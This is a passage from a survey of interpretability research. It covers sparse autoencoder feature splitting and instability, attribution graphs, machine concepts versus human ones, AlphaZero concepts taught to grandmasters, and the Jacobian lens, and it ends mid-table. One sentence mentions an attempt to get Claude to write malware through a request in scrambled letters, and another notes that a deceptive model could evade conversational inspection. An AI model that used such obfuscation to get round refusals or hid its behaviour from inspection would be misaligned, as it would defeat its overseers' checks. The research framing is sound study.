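Lengthening a sparse autoencoder's list of features can change existing entries as well as add missing ones, which suggests that the list is not the network's true set of features. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving entries from longer lists into shorter ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the shorter list had been incomplete. Others could replace existing entries that behaved similarly. Leask also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a list and found that many were combinations of more basic ones, so an entry in a long list is not necessarily a basic unit.

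The training objective encourages such combinations. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, one for each. A list of these six directions needs two active entries for a red circle, while a list of nine entries, one for each coloured shape, needs only one. If all directions have length 1 and colours are at right angles to shapes, the total strength of the active entries also falls from 2 to about 1.4. The nine-entry list therefore scores better on the training objective, although it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

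Splitting can happen even without such combinations. Makelov and colleagues generated artificial data with exactly two underlying features. For a wide range of penalties, a list of 1,000 random entries scored better on the training objective than the best list of two entries.

In a related problem called absorption, the entry for a general feature is inactive on some inputs that have the feature. Suppose every word that starts with S adds a unit vector u to the activation x, and the word "short" also adds a unit vector v, at right angles to u. A list that contains u and v represents the two features separately and needs both entries for "short". Another list contains u and u + v. Its first entry has strength max(0, (u − v) · x), which is 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short", and its second is active only for "short". Both lists rebuild every activation exactly, but the second never needs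 more than one entry at a time.

Chanin and colleagues, who derived this effect, also found it in Gemma 2 2B. An entry for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and an entry for that specific word activated instead. When they switched off the more specific entry, the model became much less likely to name the correct first letter. The general entry's most active examples would not reveal this gap, because they all start with S. In tests on first letters, average absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher for longer and sparser lists.

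Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations may reduce splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model (67 million parameters), the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available varied eightfold. It is unclear whether this would hold for a large model.

### Different lists from different random starts

Training starts from random numbers, and different starts can produce different lists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared lists of 131,000 entries for the same layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the entries had a close match in the other list. For shorter lists on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, the share was 42%, and about 35% of entries appeared in only one of nine runs. Some of these had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated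 country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses features that people could understand.

The missing entries may matter less than these numbers suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than for Llama, but the model and list were smaller and the test for a match was looser. Most entries reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were less active and more often described punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable entries.

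Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from different runs cover much the same part of activation space, just as two people can use different pairs of axes to describe every point on a map. In such cases the region is a property of the network, but the individual entries in the list, and any labels attached to them, depend partly on each run's random starting point.

Curved features cause similar trouble. Two coordinates are enough to describe the circle of weekdays, but a sparse list does better with seven entries, one for each day, because only one is active at a time. Someone reading the labels would then see seven separate features, because the order of the days would appear only in the angles between the directions. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with five kinds of sparse autoencoder. Each entry covered part of a curved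 feature, and the reconstruction kept improving as entries were added well beyond the number of dimensions the feature occupied. For calendar years, most lists contained separate entries for decades and for final digits. Accurate descriptions of the individual entries can therefore miss the feature they represent together.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from one feature to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs to trace these steps for a single prompt. Anthropic used such graphs to find that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths.

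A transformer alternates blocks that process one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with attention heads that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head takes a weighted average over those tokens, and its weights, the attention pattern, depend on the activations. The network also normalises activations by dividing them by a measure of their size. All of these operations are non-linear. Ameisen and colleagues deal with them as follows:

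1. **Replace the blocks.** They train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a block does to an activation instead of rebuilding the activation. In their version, an entry reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later block.
2. **Freeze the rest.** They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers it divides by in normalisation, and treat them as constants. Attention then becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights, and normalisation becomes multiplication by a fixed number.
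3. **Add the errors.** They add back the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's imitation. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes.
4. **Draw the arrows.** The input to entry t, before its threshold, is now exactly h_t = Σ a_s w_(s→t), where a_s is the strength of an earlier entry (or an error or input token) and w_(s→t) is a fixed weight. Each term in the sum is one arrow.

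The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to entries that promote each word's first letter, and then to the answer.

The sum in step 4 is exact for this prompt, as a gradient is exact at a single point, but it may not stay accurate when activations change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing activations in both the frozen model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so the researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original model.

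### What the error nodes and the freezing hide

Error nodes ensure that a graph always reproduces the model's output on its prompt, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is correct. These nodes have no incoming arrows and no interpretation. In an 18-layer model with 10 million transcoder entries, 39% of the influence along paths from the prompt to the output passed through at least one error node. In one attempt to get Claude to write malware using a request in scrambled letters, almost every node on the request was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

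Without the error nodes or the freezing, the 18-layer model with transcoders chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoders' average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but errors in one layer affect the input to the next and can build up. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

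Freezing attention hides why the model attended to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

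Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. The score that a head gives to an earlier token, before it converts scores into weights, is a product of the activations at the two tokens. If each activation is a sum of directions, the score becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢ · W d′ⱼ)

plus terms for constants and errors. Here zᵢ and dᵢ are the strengths and directions at the current token, z′ⱼ and d′ⱼ are those at the earlier one, and W is a table of weights belonging to the head. Every term is an interaction between two features.

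In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. When Kamath and colleagues moved these features to another option, the model's answer moved too. But the method uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through the blocks are no longer linear and may hold only close to the particular prompt. It also explains each attention score separately, although a head's weights depend on how the scores compare. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a way to find, without a replacement model, what causes a head to attend to a token.

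### Whether a complete list would be enough

Some researchers have hoped to make AI systems safe by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. Smith argues that this plan depends on what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that people can understand each direction by itself. If both were true, a long enough list would describe the model's whole computation.

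The second claim can fail even if the first is true. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A network could use a direction for such a variable, and the inputs that activate it would explain very little. Smith argues that a direction's meaning depends on how the rest of the network uses it. In small language models, he found entries that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, although the examples that activated them most suggested something more specific.

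Smith also argues that a system can know something without representing it anywhere, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of tacit knowledge. A chess program might choose a move by searching thousands of positions, with no variable that stores the reason for the choice. If a network has many separate habits that together serve a goal, there may be no direction that represents the goal. The chess example applies better to whole systems than to networks, because the search in a program such as AlphaZero runs outside its network. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model.

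In the comments on the essay, readers asked what evidence could count against such a vague hypothesis. Smith answered that a mechanism would count if it clearly does something but is hard to describe in terms of directions. One reader suggested that a transformer's ordinary blocks are already an example. Transcoders partly answer this, since they imitate those blocks with sparse directions well enough to trace some computations, though the imitation is far from complete. Attribution graphs also partly address the point about use, because they connect each entry to what it affects. But they do so one prompt at a time, and Ameisen and colleagues found the connections that hold across all prompts mostly hard to understand.

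Shi and colleagues instead argue that the failures of sparse autoencoders are not evidence against superposition or linear features. Absorption, for example, occurs with just two features at right angles, so the training objective causes it. This is a good defence of the theory, but the plan to check every feature still requires a method that finds them all.

Smith works on sparse autoencoders himself and accepts that many features are directions. He thinks the value of a list depends on its purpose. One well-tested entry can establish that a model represents something worrying. Failing to find such an entry is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the feature could be in the unexplained part of the activation, spread over many entries, or not represented as a direction at all.

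## Whether human concepts can cover what a network represents

A sparse autoencoder's features come from the network, but people can use only the ones they can describe, and some may have no suitable description. Researchers who worry about this make claims of different strengths. The weakest is that any fixed list of human concepts is too short. A stronger claim is that human language is too limited, even when people combine its words freely. The strongest is that people could never learn the missing concepts. These claims need different evidence, because a list can omit concepts that English can express, and people can use examples to learn concepts they struggle to put into words.

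### How much a fixed list can distinguish

A list of n yes-or-no concepts sorts inputs into at most 2ⁿ groups, since each concept can at most double the number. Twenty concepts, for example, give at most 1,048,576 groups. An explanation that uses only these concepts must predict the same output for every input in a group, whether it combines the concepts in a weighted sum or in a more complicated way. If the network's outputs differ within a group, the explanation must be wrong about some inputs in that group.

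The size of the error depends on how much the outputs vary within each group. Suppose a network's credit score equals the applicant's income, and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the only concept is "income above 0.5", the best explanation predicts 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half, which explains 75% of the variance. Adding "above 0.25" and "above 0.75" raises this to 94%. These three concepts produce only four groups, because nobody can be above 0.75 without being above 0.5. Three concepts that produced all eight possible groups could explain 98%, but some of them would have to be strange, such as "in the second or fourth quarter of the range".

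In practice, a list of concepts fails more often because its concepts divide the inputs in the wrong places than because it allows too few groups, which is rare. Eight yes-or-no concepts could in principle distinguish the 200 bird species in CUB, and the usual 112 allow about 5 × 10³³ groups. But "red bill" puts both species of tern in one group, and a hundred more concepts that the two species share would not separate them. Graded scores remove the limit on the number of groups, because a single number can distinguish any number of inputs, but the "red bill" scores of 0.62 and 0.60 separated the terns only by leaking the species.

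The 2ⁿ limit applies to one particular list of concepts. People can always add another concept, or describe something new by combining old ones, so a claim about language as a whole needs a different argument.

### Counting descriptions and properties

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that even all finite descriptions together are too few. They use M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the rest of M xeno-representations, which are machine concepts, or features with no close human counterpart.

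Their argument has five steps:

1. A property of an internal state, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the set of states that have it. Any set of states counts as a property.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols, which can be English, mathematics or computer code.
3. Finite strings are countable, which means that someone could put them all in a numbered list, for example with shorter strings first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Each string describes at most one property, so the describable properties are countable too.
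4. If activations can be any real numbers, a layer has infinitely many possible states.
5. The sets of states are then not countable, by a theorem of Georg Cantor's. Take any numbered list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and choose a different state zᵢ for each one. Now define a new property that zᵢ has exactly when it lacks Pᵢ. The new property differs from every property on the list, so no numbered list can contain them all.

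It follows that some properties of internal states have no finite description.

The proof is correct, but most of the properties it covers are arbitrary collections of states. Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if it consistently tracks some regularity and plays a part in the network's computation. They accept that the proof doesn't show whether any representation lacks a description. The same proof would apply to a thermometer, which people don't find mysterious even though most sets of temperatures have no finite description either.

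Every feature that a real network uses has a finite description, because a trained network is a file of limited length. If a unit in the next layer responds to some property of the current activation, the weights in the file and the unit's location describe that property exactly. Computer code counts as a description in the argument, so the weights and location qualify as one. No finite network could compute the properties that have no description.

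Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that this removes the strict gap. A layer with N possible states has 2^N possible properties, and someone could in principle describe any of them by listing its states. But most of these descriptions must be long. Fewer than 2^L strings of zeros and ones are shorter than L bits, so fewer than 2^L properties can have descriptions that short. A layer of just ten on-off units has 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties. Fewer than one in a thousand of those properties have a description shorter than 1,014 bits, whatever language people use.

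Nearly all properties would take far more space to describe than a large network takes up, so the network can't be using them. But a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes, while a description that people can work with is perhaps a page long. So the model could have many features whose shortest description is too long to be useful. Comparing sizes can't show whether trained networks have such features, because that depends on what training produces.

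Pierucci and colleagues treat whether human concepts can cover what a network represents as a question for experiment. They would look for an internal structure that researchers can find repeatedly in many contexts, that has specific effects when altered, and for which every available description is weak or unstable. To rule out accidents, researchers would compare its effects with those of matched random directions and test them on new data. The paper gives only hypothetical examples, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes how people read a legal rule. "Broken expectation" roughly fits all three, but the feature might be more specific.

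These criteria would need to be tighter, because an arbitrary mixture of ordinary features could meet them. Researchers can reliably locate such a mixture, altering it changes the output, and no single description fits it. The directions that Bau and colleagues got by rotating a layer were mixtures of this kind.

Pierucci and colleagues also discuss points between the activations for unrelated concepts, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A point halfway between two activations always exists, but they note that it is only interesting if the model's later computation depends on it in a stable way. The weekday experiments on Llama suggest caution, since moving an activation halfway to the next day barely changed the times the model predicted.

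### New words for machine concepts

In their 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they treat interpretability as a problem of communication between the two. A new word could stand for a machine concept that people need to learn or a human concept that a machine needs to learn. Words that stay in use tend to be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reusable, and people can combine them with other words. Hewitt and colleagues want explanations of networks to have the same advantages.

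One view they oppose is that people already have all the words they need, because a longer description can always replace a missing word. They concede that a description may exist for any concept, but object that long descriptions are clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to spell out its meaning every time, and they couldn't form words such as "houseboat". This objection is about length, so it fits what remains of the counting argument for real networks, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that language can't express machine concepts.

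Hewitt and colleagues also argue that a complete map of a network's features and circuits wouldn't be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but they argue that the map alone doesn't provide a meaningful understanding of it. They acknowledge that new words have a similar limitation, because people can use a word to refer to a concept without understanding it, and someone still has to find out what the word means.

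Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model could help with this. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, and put it in requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer". They paired each request with an answer of the intended kind, such as a single sentence. Training changed only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. The researchers then asked the model to describe the word in English. To check the description, they substituted it for the word in the request and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

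In the table, 0% means that the model answered as it normally does, and 100% means that its answers matched the training examples.

| Kind of answer | Learned word | Model's description of the word | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
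| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked well on average, but the researchers had chosen seven human concepts, so the test couldn't show whether a machine concept could be described in English. A failed description would also be hard to interpret, because a model may describe a feature badly even when the feature is easy to describe. For example, "Use the word 'like' a lot" is a good description of the "like" concept, but the model's own description had less than a third of the intended effect.

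In an informal test described in the same paper, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word that produced single-sentence answers, and its suggestions included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in a way that people wouldn't expect. This is good evidence that models can use a familiar word differently from people, and that two models can share the difference. English can still express the concept, though, with the word "brief".

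Another of their new words was closer to a machine concept. The researchers used it to request answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability, and people can't readily tell which answers those are. The word gave the researchers some control over this property, while examples in the prompt generally didn't. A word can therefore help control a model before anyone can explain what it means.

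### Whether models converge

Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models improve, contrary to the view that it will close by itself. Models still respond to adversarial examples that people can't reason about, and systems that outperform people are likely to have more concepts that people lack. This is a prediction rather than a finding, and better performance can also come from using familiar concepts faster or more accurately.

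Researchers have more direct evidence on whether models converge with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To test it, researchers run matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, through two networks and compare the activations. Global measures compare the overall arrangement of the activations, while local measures compare each input's neighbours, for example by counting how many of its ten nearest in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other.

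Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which bigger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike, one of which is by being wider. When each activation is a list of d numbers and networks are compared on n inputs, the score that unrelated networks get by chance on common global measures grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The chance score for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

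Deeper networks also give more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling one network's activations, so that they no longer matched the other network's inputs, and recalculating the score each time. They counted a real score only if it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. For comparisons across layers, they also took the highest score in each shuffle. After this correction, the apparent global convergence largely disappeared. Vision and language models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

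The global result is disputed. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the highest score over layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also notes that Gröger and colleagues' findings do not settle how to interpret strong local agreement alongside weak global similarity.

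Even complete convergence between models wouldn't mean that they had converged with people. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could arrive at the same distinction without people having a concept for it. Agreement between two networks about which inputs are neighbours also doesn't show that they have the same features, because rotating an activation space changes what each unit responds to but keeps every input's neighbours the same.

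### Patterns that classifiers share and people don't use

Image classifiers share some patterns that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues found that datasets contain brittle patterns that predict the label, and they built a training set to isolate them. They altered each picture slightly so that an existing network misclassified it as the next class on a list, then labelled it as that class. Every label in this set looks wrong to a person, so a network that learned to classify by the visible object would misclassify ordinary pictures. But networks trained on the set classified many ordinary test pictures correctly, so they must have learned patterns in the alterations that also occur in unaltered pictures.

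This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The kinds that did better on ordinary test pictures after this training were fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. One would expect this if some kinds of network are more likely than others to learn the same brittle patterns as the ResNet-50.

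A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questions how useful these brittle patterns are. It tested them with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from pictures without labels. The brittle patterns were hardly usable, while patterns that survive small alterations were nearly as useful as ordinary pictures. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. The paper concludes that the brittle patterns are shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training.

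If so, they are probably not general facts about objects that people have overlooked. But a classifier trained on labels uses them, so an explanation of it that leaves them out will be wrong.

An adversarial example doesn't always involve a machine concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* discusses a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a small alteration. The paper argues that even if the altered fur looks like a gibbon's to the classifier, the panda's shape should have outweighed it. The problem would then be how the classifier combines shape and texture, both familiar concepts. The paper leaves open what the brittle patterns are and whether people could learn to understand them. It mentions the suggestion that they are complex textures, or details of local shape, that people don't rely on.

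### Why searches mostly find human concepts

Researchers mostly report familiar concepts, which may seem surprising if networks can easily learn patterns that people don't use. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Their explanation is that most methods can find only what people already have a name for. Probes, for example, need labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes the same point about TCAV, which can find a concept only if someone can supply examples of it.

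*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) relates the problem to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false, because the true one may not be in the set. Network Dissection has this weakness because its vocabulary is fixed. Räz adds that letting people choose their own labels helps only partly. Where people see an aeroplane, the network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit the same part of the picture.

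Finding human concepts in a network shows little about what share of its features are human concepts. If researchers test 50 concepts and find 45, those 45 could be nearly all of the network's features or one in a thousand. Methods that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, are less biased toward human concepts, but Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can label them.

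The bias would hide machine concepts if they were common, but it isn't evidence that they are common. A representation that looks alien can also turn out to match a human concept, as one in the Othello network did once researchers tried the labels "mine" and "yours".

Chess networks are useful here because some learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes on its network for more than 100 human chess concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

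Many of these concepts could be read, at least in part, from the trained network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the difference in pieces between the two sides. As training went on, the weights for the pieces approached the values human players use. A network can therefore arrive at some human concepts without learning them from people.

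The match was much less complete in the later layers. For many concepts, the probes became more accurate over roughly the first half of the network's 20 blocks and then levelled off or got worse. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that finds recurring patterns without labels, and most of the patterns it found in later layers remain unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. Accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones.

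Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards "alien representations", but low accuracy doesn't show what has replaced the human concepts. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's later layers may compute features that were not on the list of concepts, or may be selecting a move, which no longer requires everything the earlier layers computed.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

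To look for concepts that people lack, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. The method uses these continuations as follows:

1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
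2. For each position, compare the network's activations along the continuation AlphaZero prefers with those along worse ones. Find a direction, using as few units as possible, along which the preferred continuation scores higher at every step. If the plan is to avoid something, it should score lower instead.
3. Check that the concept is teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which agrees with the teacher on less than 20% of the concept's test positions, trains on other positions that illustrate the concept. It should improve more than it would by training on random positions.
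4. Check that the concept is new. Rebuild its direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. Keep the concept only if AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction.

The teachability check removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty check removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% survived.

The novelty check is indirect because it compares games rather than what people know. A grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play. Schut and colleagues accept that judging a chess concept's novelty is partly subjective, and they chose to compare games as a more objective measure.

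Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to find AlphaZero's move by themselves. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

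| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, this pattern of whole-number gains and losses can't give a standard error below about 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

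Another problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated puzzles for comparison, so the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players this strong already look for unusual moves routinely. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

The concepts seem to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it somewhere else, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, before moving it to the grandmaster's square. This weakness later lets White trade the queen for a knight and a bishop, which chess players normally avoid. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

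The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four. Schut and colleagues could explain each plan in ordinary chess terms, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster may therefore have learned something from the examples that nobody had fully put into words. This is modest evidence that people can learn machine concepts, and weaker evidence that language can't express them, because a better description of what the puzzles share may exist.

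The study can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the selection favoured concepts that another network learned quickly from a few examples. The rejected candidates weren't necessarily too hard for people, since Schut and colleagues say that some or many of the original candidates were already familiar or applied to only one position. They also searched only for single directions, so they would have missed any concept that the network represents another way.

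It would be very hard to prove that people can't learn a concept, since a better teacher might succeed where another failed. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest using language models as the teachers. A version of AlphaZero that could hold a conversation might work out what a player already understands and set puzzles slightly beyond it. The paper doesn't test this idea, which depends on the model's cooperation. It accepts that conversation could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and recommends methods that examine the network directly when safety is at stake.

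## How much of a network's internal state can be put into words

In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two ways to measure how much of a language model's activation can be put into words. One turns the activation into a short list of words from the model's vocabulary, and this list accounts for at most a tenth of the variance. The other uses a second model to describe the activation in ordinary prose, and a third model can recover 60% to 80% of the variance from the description. Neither figure measures how much of the activation people could understand.

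### The Jacobian lens

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its final activation by a table of weights, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Later layers still have to transform a middle-layer activation before it reaches this step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) replaces those later layers with a single linear map, the Jacobian lens.

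The map comes from gradients. Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ on token t, and let h_final,t′ be the final activation on the same token or a later one. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is a table of the rates at which each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier one. The lens uses the average of these tables:

J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average runs over both tokens and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which resemble the model's training data. To read an activation, researchers compute

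lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual normalisation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. They then look at the highest-ranked tokens. Each token also gets its own direction at every layer. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over contexts, to produce the token now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

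The lens makes both of the usual simplifications, since it is linear and its list of concepts is the model's vocabulary. SmoothGrad averages gradients over small alterations to one input, but the lens averages them over unrelated texts, so it doesn't describe the model accurately on any particular prompt. It averages this widely because a gradient from one prompt partly reflects what the model happens to be doing with a concept there, and averaging is meant to leave only the general tendency to produce the word. But effects that depend on context can cancel out. If a direction raised a word's score in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half, the lens would give that direction no weight for the word, just as the best weighted sum for XOR gives no weight to either variable.

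### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also read tokens from middle layers. The logit lens applies W_U directly to a layer's activations, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity. This works fairly well in late layers, where activations are already close to their final form. The tuned lens instead trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

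Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a prompt whose answer is "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens gave "red" at every layer from 38% of the way through, so it did not show the intermediate step, "Mars".

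The Jacobian lens found the intermediate word more reliably than either alternative on six kinds of prompt where that word was known, even when it was averaged over only ten prompts. But the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network.

The tuned lens learns to use anything in the activation that correlates with the final answer, including early signs of what kind of word it will be, so it can predict the answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens measures how the output responds to a small change in the activation, so it depends less on such correlations. Matching a model's outputs closely can therefore make a method worse at revealing the steps that lead to them.

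### A tenth of the variance

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions. If a sum could include any number of token directions, with positive or negative weights, it could reproduce almost any activation exactly. The share of an activation that can be put into words therefore depends on how many tokens the sum may use.

Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a sum of a few token directions with positive weights, and they call the set of points such sums can reach the J-space. They usually allow up to 25 directions, because beyond about that number, extra token directions improve the reconstruction no more than random ones do. With up to 25 directions, the J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. This result applies to short lists of single tokens, and a longer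 list or a full sentence might capture more.

The next experiments tested whether this small part matters. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers asked Claude to talk about it, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a sum of 16 token directions, which accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder.

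In one test, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item, such as soccer for rugby, using only one part of the concept vectors at a time. They scaled all the changes to the same size and checked whether the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers.

A second test used two-step questions like the one about spiders. This time the researchers built the vectors by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same unstated concept but ask different things about it. The J-space part held about 10% to 15% of the variance. A swap counted as successful if the answer for the new concept became the model's top choice.

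| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
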